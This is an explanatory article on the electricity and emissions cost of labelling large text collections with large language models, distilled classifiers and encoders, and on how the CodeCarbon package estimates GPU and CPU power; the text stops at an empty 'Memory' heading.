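# The energy and carbon cost of labelling text in bulk with large language models or smaller distilled models, and how it is estimated

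## Labelling text in bulk with a large model or a small one

Bulk labelling means using a machine to assign a category, a score or an extracted field to every document in a large collection. Political scientists use it to sort tweets by theme, online shops to check whether a product matches a search, and developers of language models to choose web pages for training. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, the developers labelled 7.751 billion web documents by quality, topic and format.

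A large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, can label a text from written instructions alone. A small classifier must learn its one narrow task from labelled examples, but it needs far less computing for each document. The electricity a labelling job uses depends largely on which of the two labels the whole collection.

### Two routes through one job

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, calculated what it would have cost to label 6.2 million tweets on four dimensions with GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The tweets came from a 2024 study of identity-oriented news coverage by Daniel Hopkins and two colleagues.

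To label text directly with an LLM, a person writes instructions that describe the categories, and a program sends them to the LLM with each document in turn and stores the answers. LLMs handle text as tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. The instructions for the tweets were about 500 words long and a tweet about 25, so Pangakis and Wolken assumed that the program would pack ten tweets into each prompt. That meant 620,000 prompts, each with roughly 1,000 tokens of input and 150 of output. At the prices of the time, this came to $8,990. Sending each tweet separately would have repeated the instructions 6.2 million times and multiplied the input tokens by about seven.

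Label distillation uses the LLM to label only a sample of the texts. In Pangakis and Wolken's workflow, GPT-4 (the teacher) first labels 250 texts that people have already labelled, and the researcher corrects the instructions where the two disagree. GPT-4 then labels 1,000 more texts. The researcher trains a small classifier (the student) on those 1,000 labels, tests it against another 1,000 human-labelled texts, and runs it on everything else. For the tweets, Pangakis and Wolken put the cost of labelling and training at under $15. A full account also has to include the electricity used to make the student.

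The usual student is an encoder classifier. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small final layer, the classification head, converts that list into a score for each category. The classifier writes no text. *Luxical* (2025) describes a widely used example, the FineWeb-Edu filter, which is a classification head on an encoder, trained on scores that the LLM Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave to web pages for educational quality. BERT, the best-known encoder, has about 110 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Pangakis and Wolken cite an outside estimate that GPT-4 has more than 1.7 trillion parameters. A model with fewer parameters generally does less arithmetic for each token.

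Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. A GPU works efficiently only when it processes many documents at once, which is called batching. Batching differs from packing ten tweets into one prompt, which the model treats as a single long text. With batching, small encoders can label very large collections. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a suite of French-English models, reports training one such encoder on 500,000 machine-labelled documents and running it at 20,000 documents a second, with at most 512 tokens read from each. Labelling 6.5 billion documents took roughly 2,800 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

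### How close the student comes to the teacher

Pangakis and Wolken compared labelling by GPT-4 with labelling by smaller models on 14 classification tasks from published social science. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that belong to the category) with recall (the share of texts in the category that were flagged). The median was 0.592 for GPT-4 and 0.586 for BERT trained on GPT-4's labels. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reached a median of only 0.42 on the same labels, so the choice of small model mattered. BERT trained on 1,000 human labels did slightly better than GPT-4, at 0.62.

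Climate Policy Radar, which maintains searchable collections of climate laws, court cases and funded projects, used a distilled model to label passages about "finance flow", the transfer of economic value from one party to another, as Kalyan Dutia described in January 2026. Keyword rules could not handle this category. A rule that looks for "grant" also catches "I grant you permission", and a rule that looks for sums of money also catches money that someone merely holds. The organisation's policy specialists wrote the guidelines and tuned a prompt for GPT-5, GPT-5 labelled 5,500 passages, and Dutia trained a BERT-type model on them to run across 30,000 documents. On 446 test passages the smaller model reached an F1 of 0.828 against 0.846 for GPT-5, a gap too small to mean much on a test of that size. The smaller model had lower precision (0.788 against 0.906) and higher recall (0.872 against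 0.793), so it raised more false alarms but missed fewer real cases. Dutia gives no electricity figure for either model. Nearly all of the organisation's other live classifiers are plain keyword patterns, which need less computing than any model.

A student trained only on machine labels tends to learn the teacher's mistakes. To counter this in *RED-CT*, a system designed partly to use less energy, Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues (2024) had experts relabel the 10% of texts on which the LLM was least confident, and gave less weight to uncertain labels in training. Their students then beat the LLM's own labels in six of eight tests, compared with only one, narrowly, without those measures.

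The teacher can also label fewer texts if the student's uncertainty guides the choice of sample. *LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025), by staff of the US Federal Reserve Board, describes a program that draws texts at random, measures the current student's uncertainty about each, and uses that uncertainty as the probability of sending the text to the teacher. Most texts that the student can already label with confidence are therefore left out. Compared with random sampling, the method cut the number of teacher labels needed by up to 80%.

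The cost gap between large and small models remains with LLMs newer than GPT-4. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, estimated that Anthropic's Opus 5 would cost $17,273 to judge 2.62 million pairs of search query and product one at a time, with a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the categories) of 0.609. They also gave Opus 5 the whole collection, a GPU and a limited budget, and left it to build something cheaper. That cost $26.28 on average, but macro-F1 fell to 0.499. Across ten LLMs and three tasks, 31 of 60 such attempts scored below simple label distillation, represented by the better of two small student models trained by a fixed script. These dollar amounts are a poor guide to electricity use, because they count tokens bought from the LLM's provider and leave out whatever the agent ran on its own GPU for up to ten hours.

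Students vary widely in size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes training one student with 0.5 billion parameters and another with 8 billion on the same several hundred thousand LLM labels. The two had similar classification scores, but the smaller one rejected documents that later proved valuable as training data. Running the larger one on every document would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The developers instead used a cascade, a chain of filters, which kept about 95% of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the computing. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which a 32-billion-parameter LLM labelled 14 million documents and a student with 0.5 billion parameters learned from those labels. A classifier with 73 million parameters, working from ready-made numerical summaries of the texts, then made it practical to test filters on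 tens of billions of documents. That last step lowered exact-match accuracy by 7.5%.

Jev, a product from TypeSafe AI available since September 2026, falls between the two routes. It takes text and questions as an LLM does but returns only numbers, such as a probability for each category (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). It needs no training for each task. Sonthalia and colleagues projected that labelling the 2.62 million pairs with Jev would cost $105, at a macro-F1 of 0.531. Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, still expects a special-purpose classifier to match Jev on accuracy, speed and cost for a narrow, well-defined problem.

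### Three kinds of model called "distilled"

The word "distilled" covers models with very different appetites for electricity.

Label distillation, as above, produces a classifier that outputs a category or a score. The encoder it is built on may also have "distil" in its name because of an earlier, separate distillation. Dutia's student model started from distilRoBERTa, a smaller model trained to imitate RoBERTa before GPT-5 labelled any passages.

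A distilled model can also be a smaller LLM that is trained on a larger one's written output and produces text token by token. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained three such models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on annotations from several leading LLMs. Each model fills in 18 fields for every document. The models learned the guidelines in training, so their prompts need about 800 tokens of instructions, compared with about 14,000 for the teacher LLMs. On an NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU, the 4-billion-parameter version took 10.3 GPU-hours per million documents. The *Gaperon* encoder took about 0.4, but it read only the opening of each document and gave a quality rating instead of 18 fields.

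Among distilled models, reasoning models are the most likely to use more energy than their size suggests. The Chinese company DeepSeek made a set of them by training existing Qwen and Llama models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples written by its large reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents them as an answer to the heavy energy use of LLMs, and they are far smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters. But they also learned to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. For a labelling job, the relevant comparison is with an ordinary model of the same size, which has as many parameters to run but can stop after naming the category, and so generates far fewer tokens.

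In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) of the German Environment Agency had a range of models sort 189 public comments on the search for a nuclear waste site into 14 categories, using a server with H100 GPUs. The reasoning distillate of Llama 8B used about 14 times as much energy as the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and was right 37% of the time, compared with 35%. The 70-billion-parameter distillate also used about 14 times as much energy as its ordinary counterpart and was slightly less accurate.

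### Power, energy and emissions

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, so a device running at one watt for an hour uses 3,600 joules, or one watt-hour (Wh). A thousand watt-hours make one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit used on household electricity bills.

Zschache and Hartwig's run with the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, on two H100 GPUs, shows the calculation:

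1,082.82 watts × 161.59 seconds ≈ 174,973 joules

174,973 joules ÷ 3,600 ≈ 48.60 Wh

The software package CodeCarbon estimated the average wattage here from GPU readings and assumptions about the rest of the machine. Most published figures in this field are similar software estimates.

Average power alone can be misleading about energy use. The reasoning distillate of Llama 8B drew slightly less power than the ordinary model, at 554 watts against 572. But it used much more energy, because it ran for 518 seconds while the ordinary model finished in 37.

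Analysts estimate the emissions of a labelling job by multiplying the energy it uses by the carbon intensity of the electricity, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) per kilowatt-hour (kWh). CO2e combines the carbon dioxide that power stations release with smaller amounts of other greenhouse gases, such as methane, which are converted into the quantity of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, usually over 100 years. A job that uses 100 kWh causes 40 kg of CO2e on a grid at 400 grams per kWh and 5 kg on a grid at 50 grams. Energy is therefore a better basis than emissions for comparing models, because the same work can cause very different emissions on different grids.

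### Energy per 1,000 labels

Energy figures are given per run, per query or per token, which makes them hard to compare. Energy per run depends on how many documents the researchers labelled. Energy per token makes a reasoning distillate look more efficient than it is, because the energy is spread over hundreds of tokens that aren't part of the label. Energy per label is more useful to someone with a collection to label, but the number is inconveniently small for a small classifier, so energy per 1,000 labels is a better unit. For the run above, it is 48.60 Wh ÷ 189 × 1,000, or about 257 Wh.

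These are five of Zschache and Hartwig's results on the 189 comments, converted in the same way. All are CodeCarbon estimates, averaged over ten runs on H100 GPUs.

| Model | GPUs | Wh for 189 texts | Wh per 1,000 labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 1 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 5.86 | 31 | 0.35 |
| Reasoning distillate of Llama 8B | 1 | 79.64 | 421 | 0.37 |
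| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 48.60 | 257 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning distillate of Llama 70B | 2 | 702.06 | 3,715 | 0.46 |

The linear classifier works on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a small encoder. It was trained on 189 human-labelled comments from the same collection, while the LLMs had only instructions, so the comparison favours it. Its energy figure is also rough, because the job lasted 1.6 seconds and CodeCarbon took a power reading every 15 seconds. Neither point comes close to explaining the 400-fold difference in energy use between it and Llama 3.1 70B. The accuracy ranking is less certain than the energy ranking, because at least one LLM was more accurate than the best simple classifier on each of four other datasets that Zschache and Hartwig tried.

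The accuracy column matters as much as the energy column, since a program that gave every text the same label would use almost no electricity. In Pangakis and Wolken's 14 tasks, the category of interest covered 16% of the texts on average, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 84% of the time. Its F1 would be zero, which is why researchers prefer F1 for rare categories.

The work needed to produce 1,000 labels depends on the texts and the task. Labelling 1,000 tweets means processing less text than labelling 1,000 reports, and filling in a form with 18 fields means generating more text than answering yes or no.

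## What sets the energy needed to label one document

An LLM handles a labelling request in two phases: prefill, in which it processes the instructions and the document, and decode, in which it writes the answer one token at a time. Most research on LLM energy use concerns chat, coding and mathematics, where answers run to hundreds or thousands of tokens and decode uses most of the electricity. A label may be only three tokens long, so some of the best-known findings from that research do not apply to labelling.

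### Prefill and decode

During prefill, the model computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, for every prompt token. It stores them in the GPU's memory, in the KV cache, and reuses them each time it produces a later token. The GPU can process many prompt tokens in parallel, so its arithmetic units stay busy.

Each decode step produces one token. The GPU first has to read the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic that follows. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the model generates text, and the GPU keeps drawing power while it waits for data. *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) reports that an idle H100 draws about 120 watts.

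In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured both phases on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, using energy readings from NVML, NVIDIA's software interface for monitoring its GPUs. When Llama 3.1 8B read four prompts of 2,048 tokens and wrote one token for each, the GPU was active 98% of the time and drew about 559 watts. When it wrote 128 tokens for each, activity fell to 57% and power to 273 watts.

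The GPU drew less power on longer answers but used more energy, because they took more time. With 16 prompts of 2,048 tokens, it used 1,028 joules (J) when each answer was one token long and 11,455 J when each was 512 tokens long. This is about 0.03 J for each prompt token and 1.3 J, or about 40 times as much, for each further output token. Reading a whole 2,048-token prompt used about as much energy as writing 50 tokens.

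A common rule of thumb is that only the length of the output matters for energy use, but this can fail when prompts are long and answers are very short. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) describes tests with prompts of 16 to 2,048 tokens and answers fixed at 256 tokens, in which prefill, the processing of the prompt, used a negligible share of the energy. Energy rose almost linearly with the number of output tokens. *Towards Green AI* (2026), a study of coding tasks, found that prefill's share was no longer small when prompts were 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and answers were at most 10. Bulk labelling also combines long prompts with very short answers, so prefill can matter there too.

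### A formula for one request

Vellaisamy and colleagues describe the energy of a batch of requests with two equations:

batch energy = fixed energy + N × energy per decode step

fixed energy = energy to read the prompts + energy to set up the run

The energy per request is the batch energy divided by B, the number of requests in the batch. If each prompt in a labelling job holds one document, this is also the energy per label. The energy per output token is the batch energy divided by B × N, where N is the number of tokens in each answer.

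Energy per output token can fall while energy per request rises. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on the H200 with 16 prompts of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened the answers from 10 tokens to 512. Energy per output token fell from 7.46 J to 0.72 J because the fixed energy was spread over more tokens. Energy for the batch rose from 1,190 J to 5,930 J, or from about 75 J to 370 J per request. If each request produced one label, the longer answers would have used about five times as much energy per label.

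The straight-line formula is an approximation. Vellaisamy and colleagues fitted it to answers of 10, 128 and 512 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B with 512-token prompts, its estimate was 28% too low at 10 tokens, the length nearest to a label. The formula also fails for very long answers, because every new token adds to the KV cache that later steps must read. The same model used 0.55 J per token for 128-token answers and 2.36 J per token for 8,192-token answers.

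Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SweetSpot*, derived a fuller formula by counting the arithmetic and the memory traffic in each phase. With I for input tokens and O for output tokens, it reads:

energy = a×O + b×I² + c×I×O + d×I + e×O² + f

The squared and mixed terms come from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. In prefill, the work grows with the square of the prompt length, and in decode, the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. The constants a to f are fitted to each model. Across 13 models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on H100s, with inputs and outputs of 64 to 4,096 tokens, the formula's average error was 1.79%.

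For short documents the squared term hardly matters. By Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues' count of operations, it adds about 1% to the prefill arithmetic of Llama 3.1 8B at 300 tokens and about a third at 8,000.

They also found that energy per output token is highest for long inputs with very short outputs, up to 33 times as high as at the best combination of lengths. Labelling jobs almost always fall in that range. Longer answers would lower the energy per output token but increase the total energy used, without changing the label.

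### Model size

Energy use rises with the number of parameters, though often less than in proportion, because a small model leaves much of a large GPU idle. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight times the parameters of Llama 3.2 1B, but Vellaisamy and colleagues found that on the H200 it used 2.5 times the energy per output token for one request at a time and 3.2 times for batches of 16 with long answers.

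Many recent LLMs are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that on NVIDIA's B200 GPU, Qwen 3 30B A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, needed 3.6 times less energy per token than Qwen 3 32B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Total size still affects energy use because all the parameters must fit in memory. The 235-billion-parameter version, with 22 billion active, used more energy than the 32B model because it had to run on more GPUs.

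*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tests how well parameter counts and token counts, which are easy to look up, can substitute for measuring energy. The researchers ran 86 open-weight models, with 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters, on six hardware platforms ranging from a desktop GPU to a server with eight H100s. They matched each model to platforms with enough memory and used seven benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and tool use.

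Yang and Armour kept a queue of waiting requests so that each GPU always had a full batch. They calculated energy use from the GPU's power sensor readings, leaving out the beginning and end of the run, when the batch was filling or emptying. Their main figures exclude the CPU, power-supply losses and cooling. Changing the hardware altered the absolute figures but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

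The number of active parameters only weakly predicted energy use, with a rank correlation between 0.28 and 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The number of generated tokens was a better predictor, at 0.70 to 0.79, but it still put 18 to 24% of model pairs in the wrong order. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E2B generated almost the same number of tokens on one GPU, but their energy use differed by a factor of 23. Much of the apparent success of token counts came from the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. If every model in a labelling job answered with one short category name, the counts would be nearly equal and would be of little use for predicting which model uses less electricity.

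### Long prompts and shared instructions

A labelling prompt usually repeats the same instructions for every document. In Pangakis and Wolken's tweet example, about 95% of a single-tweet prompt would be identical across requests.

Prefix caching avoids most of the repeated work. The serving software keeps the keys and values it computed for the opening of one prompt and reuses them for any later prompt that opens with exactly the same tokens. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running LLMs, does this in blocks of 16 tokens by default. The instructions must come before the document, because prompts that open with different documents have almost no matching tokens to reuse.

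Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *PrefixBench-H100*, measured the energy saved by reusing the computation for a shared prompt opening. They ran Qwen2 7B on one H100, sent 40 requests one at a time that all began with the same 8,192 tokens, and sampled the GPU's power four times a second. In vLLM, reuse cut the energy per request from 443 J to 337 J, or 24%. The paper also gives a figure of 31%, which its joule figures do not support. In TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software, reuse cut the energy per request from 496 J to 399 J.

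The saving looks small because most of each request was spent generating the answer. With reuse, the first token appeared after about 0.05 seconds, but the whole request took about 1.3 seconds, and prefix caching does not shorten the time after the first token. In a labelling job with an answer of a few tokens, most of that time would disappear, and the 106 J that reuse saved would probably be more than half of the energy each request needs without reuse.

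Reuse stops working when the stored prompt openings no longer fit in the GPU's memory. When Shewale and colleagues sent prompts with 128 different 8,192-token openings and then restricted the cache, the share of input that the software could reuse fell from 68% to under 4%. A labelling job with one set of instructions is far from that limit.

Results on prefix caching conflict for small models. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) reports that it sped up reasoning models of 14 billion parameters or more but slowed 7-billion-parameter ones, whereas Shewale and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model started its answers five to six times sooner with it. Both results concern speed, and only Shewale and colleagues also measured energy. A short trial run on a few hundred documents would show whether caching helps in a given set-up.

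The document changes from prompt to prompt, so it has to go through prefill every time. The energy this takes can rise faster than the document's length. With eight prompts at a time on an H100, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B used 34 J to read prompts of 512 tokens and 687 J to read prompts of 4,096, a twentyfold increase for eight times the text. They ran most tests with a basic implementation of attention. With a more efficient one, FlashAttention-2, a 3-billion-parameter model used up to 52% less energy per output token, and the saving was greatest for long prompts in large batches. The *Gaperon* encoder avoids the problem by reading only the opening of each document, but it risks missing something further down.

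### Batching

A GPU that processes one document at a time still draws most of the power it would draw for many. Yang and Armour reran seven set-ups from their study on their eight-H100 server with only one request in progress. Throughput fell by a factor of 11 but power by only 1.5, so energy per generated token was 6.6 times higher on average (range 2.9 to 18.5).

Delavande and colleagues found a similar gap with Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, using 10,000 chat prompts of 200 to 4,000 tokens with mostly short replies. Each request used 0.12 Wh when requests ran one at a time with Transformers, a standard software library. Each used 0.0096 Wh, about 12 times less, when they were sent in a burst to a server that adds new requests to the batch as others finish. Some of that saving came from the server's faster code.

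Sending requests exactly half a second apart reportedly cut the energy a hundredfold, to 0.0011 Wh each, but this figure must leave out much of what the GPU drew. At 120 watts of idle draw, the GPU uses 60 J, or 0.017 Wh, in half a second. A labelling job has no reason to space out its requests anyway, since all the documents are available at the start.

Batching saves less energy when prompts are long, because prefill already keeps the GPU busy. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that, for 10-token answers from Llama 3.1 8B on the H200, batches of 16 cut the energy per token by a factor of 3.9 with 512-token prompts but only 1.5 with 2,048-token prompts.

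Simple batching can also waste energy, because software that processes a fixed batch usually pads short documents with blank tokens to match the longest one, and the GPU processes the blanks too. In Delavande and colleagues' tests, energy per real input token was lowest with two prompts in a batch and nearly 25% higher with 16. Sorting documents by length before grouping them removes most of the padding.

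### Lower numerical precision

LLMs normally store each parameter in 16 bits. Using 8 bits instead halves the memory needed and lets recent GPUs do more arithmetic per second, at some risk to accuracy. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs in which the developer released the same model in 16-bit form (BF16) and 8-bit form (FP8). The 8-bit versions used 27% less energy on average, and the median benchmark score fell by 0.15 points out of 100.

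Whether a model uses less energy in the 8-bit FP8 format than in 16-bit BF16 depends on how busy the GPU is. Chung and colleagues found that with batches of 8 to 16 requests, FP8 used more energy in all seven of their comparisons, by a median of 30%. With batches of 65 to 256, it used less in 11 of 12, by a median of 11%. FP8 adds conversion steps, and with small batches the GPU can't make use of the format's extra speed.

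The method of compression also affects energy use. Delavande and colleagues used bitsandbytes, a software package that stores parameters in 8 bits but converts them back as it runs. Decoding with it often took two to three times as much energy as decoding with uncompressed 32-bit numbers. For prefill, however, moving larger models from 32-bit to 16-bit or 8-bit formats cut energy use by up to a factor of four. Lower precision should therefore suit labelling fairly well, since labelling is mostly prefill and is easy to run in large batches.

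### Reasoning and answer length

Yang and Armour compared 44 set-ups with reasoning on and off, keeping the model and hardware the same. Turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. The median score rose by 4.5 points, but eight of the 44 set-ups scored lower.

The factor of 3.7 probably understates the effect of reasoning on labelling. Several of the benchmarks require long answers even without reasoning, such as a worked solution or a computer program. When the answer is a three-token label, a reasoning trace can increase the output length by a larger factor, which fits the 14-fold gap that Zschache and Hartwig found for reasoning distillates.

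Reasoning also increases the energy used per token. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one B200 GPU and found that an ordinary chat reply used 95 J, while a reasoning answer to a harder problem used 2,192 J, 23 times as much. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long. Their KV caches also filled the memory, so the GPU could handle only 128 requests at once instead of 512, and energy per token doubled.

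Capping the number of reasoning tokens limits the energy used per document. Vellaisamy and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B 300 multiple-choice science questions, one at a time, on an H100. This was the closest of their tests to a labelling task. Raising the cap from 64 to 1,024 reasoning tokens increased accuracy from 90% to 94% and energy use from 273 J to 1,170 J per question.

Ordinary models also write more than they need to. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, marked up 500 LLM replies to factual questions and found that only about 42% of the text was the answer. The rest was explanation, repetition, pleasantries and irrelevant matter. Telling the models to give only the minimal answer shortened replies by up to 88% and cut energy by up to 58%. Cutting replies off after a few tokens is riskier, because the answer did not come first in about 19% of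 them. Labelling prompts should specify that the reply contain only the label, with a limit on output tokens as a backstop.

### A worked example

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model labels a document with a 300-token prompt and a 3-token answer, then labels it again with a 300-token reasoning trace before the answer. Two sources give usable energy rates, but the rates cover different things.

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) estimates energy from the number of arithmetic operations, without measuring it. For an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, it gives 0.030 J per input token and 0.025 J per output token. Vellaisamy and colleagues fitted a formula to measurements of Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, with 16 requests at a time and 512-token prompts. Their formula gives 5.2 J of fixed energy per request plus 0.60 J per output token. Both sets of figures cover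 only the GPU.

| | Estimate from arithmetic (Vartziotis and colleagues) | Fit to measurements, 16 at a time (Vellaisamy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and set-up | 9.0 J | 5.2 J |
| 3-token answer | 0.1 J | 1.8 J |
| Total without reasoning | 9.1 J | 7.0 J |
| Energy per 1,000 labels | 2.5 Wh | 2.0 Wh |
| 300-token reasoning trace | 7.5 J | 181 J |
| Total with reasoning | 16.5 J | 188 J |
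| Energy per 1,000 labels | 4.6 Wh | 52 Wh |

There is no accuracy to set beside these figures, because they come from rates and not from a labelling run.

The two routes roughly agree when the model does not use reasoning. The measured fit is probably too low, since it falls 28% short at 10 tokens. If the whole shortfall were in the fixed part, a label would take about 11 J, or 3.2 Wh per 1,000 labels. Zschache and Hartwig's figure for the same model is about ten times higher, at 31 Wh per 1,000 labels. Their figure includes an allowance for the rest of the machine, and differences in prompt length and batching probably explain more of the gap.

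With reasoning, the two estimates of energy per label differ by a factor of 11. The arithmetic estimate assumes that writing a token takes slightly less energy than reading one, which is plausible only if the GPU handles so many requests at once that it hardly waits for memory. The measured fit comes from basic software handling 16 requests at a time, where the GPU often waits for it. A measurement quoted by Vartziotis and colleagues supports the lower estimate for efficient serving. An 8-billion-parameter model used 33 J for a request with 500 tokens in and 500 out, and their rates give 27 J for the same request. A reasoning trace could therefore nearly double the energy of a label on an efficient server and multiply it by 27 on one that handles too few requests at once.

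### An encoder classifier

An encoder classifier runs a step similar to prefill, with no decode phase or KV cache. Longer category names use no extra energy, and the classifier doesn't need instructions with each document.

Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that three small embedding models, with 0.3 to 0.6 billion parameters, use 1.2 to 2.2 thousandths of a joule per input token. At the lower rate, 300 tokens take about 0.35 J, or 0.1 Wh per 1,000 documents, compared with 2.5 Wh for the 8-billion-parameter LLM in the example. As a rough check from practice, the *Gaperon* encoder took 2,800 GPU-hours to process 6.5 billion documents of up to 512 tokens. If each GPU had drawn 700 watts throughout, the rated maximum of the most powerful H100, that would be about 1.1 J per document.

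If 200 of the 300 prompt tokens were instructions, the encoder would process only the other 100 and use about 0.03 Wh per 1,000 documents. With prefix caching, the LLM would also process only about 100 new tokens per document and use about 0.85 Wh per 1,000 documents. The remaining gap, a factor of about 26, is the ratio of the two models' parameter counts.

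## How CodeCarbon estimates electricity use and emissions

CodeCarbon, which Zschache and Hartwig used for their energy figures, is a free Python package that estimates a program's electricity use and the resulting CO2e emissions. Volunteers from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the French association Data for Good developed it with engineers from two companies. Its first releases date from November 2020. A French non-profit, also named Code Carbon, now supports the project. The latest version listed by CodeCarbon (2026) is 3.3.3, from 22 November.

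To use it, a researcher starts a tracker before the labelling loop and stops it afterwards. The package then writes a row to a file with the energy used by the GPU, the CPU and the memory, the total in kilowatt-hours, and the emissions in kilograms. CodeCarbon's *Methodology* gives the calculation as:

emissions = sum over all intervals of (power × interval length × PUE) × carbon intensity

Power is the combined draw of the GPU, CPU and memory, and an interval lasts 15 seconds by default. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a multiplier that accounts for cooling and other data centre overheads. Several inputs can come from either a hardware reading or a rule of thumb, and readers cannot tell from the final figure which was used.

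CodeCarbon estimates electricity use and emissions only for the machine it runs on. If a program sends documents to a hosted model such as GPT-5, the estimate includes the researcher's computer while it waits for replies, but not the servers running the model. The project recommends a separate package, EcoLogits, for hosted models.

### Graphics processors

When the tracker starts, it detects the hardware and chooses a source of readings for each component. For NVIDIA GPUs, it uses NVML, the library that the command-line tool nvidia-smi also uses for its readings.

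Most recent NVIDIA GPUs keep a running total of the energy they have used, in millijoules. CodeCarbon reads that total at each interval and subtracts the previous reading:

energy in the interval = counter now − counter at the last reading

average power = energy in the interval ÷ interval length

Like a household electricity meter, this kind of counter keeps adding up energy use between readings, so its total includes brief peaks and dips in power.

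GPUs older than NVIDIA's Volta generation have no energy counter, and neither do many virtualised GPUs, where several users share one card. For these GPUs, the tracker reads the power once a second, averages the readings and multiplies by the length of the interval, so it misses any change between readings. If NVML is unavailable, the tracker leaves the GPU out. An LLM labelling run recorded that way would be missing most of its electricity use, so it is worth checking the output file for a GPU energy of zero.

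### Main processors

Intel and AMD processors also have energy counters, which software reads through an interface called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). On Linux, each processor's counter appears as a file that gives the energy in microjoules, and CodeCarbon subtracts each reading from the next, as it does for the GPU.

RAPL reports several overlapping totals. One covers the whole processor package (the complete chip in its socket), another covers only the computing cores, and on some laptops a third, for the platform, also includes nearby circuits. CodeCarbon's *RAPL Metrics* includes readings from a laptop under heavy load, with 24.7 watts for the platform, 21.4 for the package and 15.4 for the cores. These add up to about 61 watts, but the laptop was drawing only 27 from its battery. By default, the tracker uses only the package figure. Some AMD chips with several dies (separate pieces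 of silicon in one package) show the same counter more than once. On one of them, an earlier version of CodeCarbon reported 137 watts when the true reading was about 68. Current versions detect and drop the duplicate.

The tracker often cannot read the RAPL counters. In 2020 security researchers showed with an attack named PLATYPUS that a program could recover secret keys by closely monitoring a processor's energy use for many hours. Linux has since restricted the counters to administrators by default. CodeCarbon's *Improve Measurement Accuracy with RAPL* explains how an administrator can give a chosen group of users access to them. Most virtual machines and containers, including much of what cloud companies rent out, have no RAPL counters.

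Without RAPL, the tracker estimates CPU power from thermal design power (TDP), the manufacturer's rating for a chip's sustained heat output. It looks up the processor in a list of more than 2,000 Intel and AMD models. If it identifies the processor but the list has no entry for it, it assumes 4 watts for each thread the processor can run. If it can't identify the processor, it assumes 85 watts.

The tracker then scales that figure by how busy the processor is, using one of two formulas depending on the tracking mode. The default, "machine" mode, attributes the whole computer's consumption to the job, while "process" mode attributes only the share used by the labelling program and any programs it starts.

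machine mode: power = TDP × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

process mode: power = TDP × share of total CPU capacity used by the program

The formulas give quite different results even when the labelling program is the only thing running. For a processor with a TDP of 200 watts:

| CPU load | Machine mode | Process mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 W | 0 W |
| 25% | 23 W | 50 W |
| 50% | 43 W | 100 W |
| 100% | 200 W | 200 W |

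At half load, switching the mode more than doubles the estimate. According to the project's documentation, the code cites no source for the cubic curve or the 10% floor. CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that, on the processors its developers profiled, machine-mode estimates ranged from roughly 60% below RAPL to 190% above it.

Older versions of CodeCarbon estimated CPU power as half of the processor's thermal design power (TDP), whatever the load. The developers wrote in the documentation for those versions that they had found no good source on how TDP relates statistically to real power. For a processor it could not identify, CodeCarbon assumed a TDP of 85 watts and so recorded 42.5 watts. That figure in an old results file usually means that CodeCarbon never measured the CPU. Current versions still use half of the TDP if psutil, the package that reads CPU load, is missing.

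A user who knows the processor's TDP can enter it in the force_cpu_power setting. This is a bad idea on a machine with working RAPL, because the tracker then ignores the RAPL counter and uses the entered value in the formulas above. In machine mode, entering 65 watts gives an estimate between 6.5 and 65 watts.

### Memory

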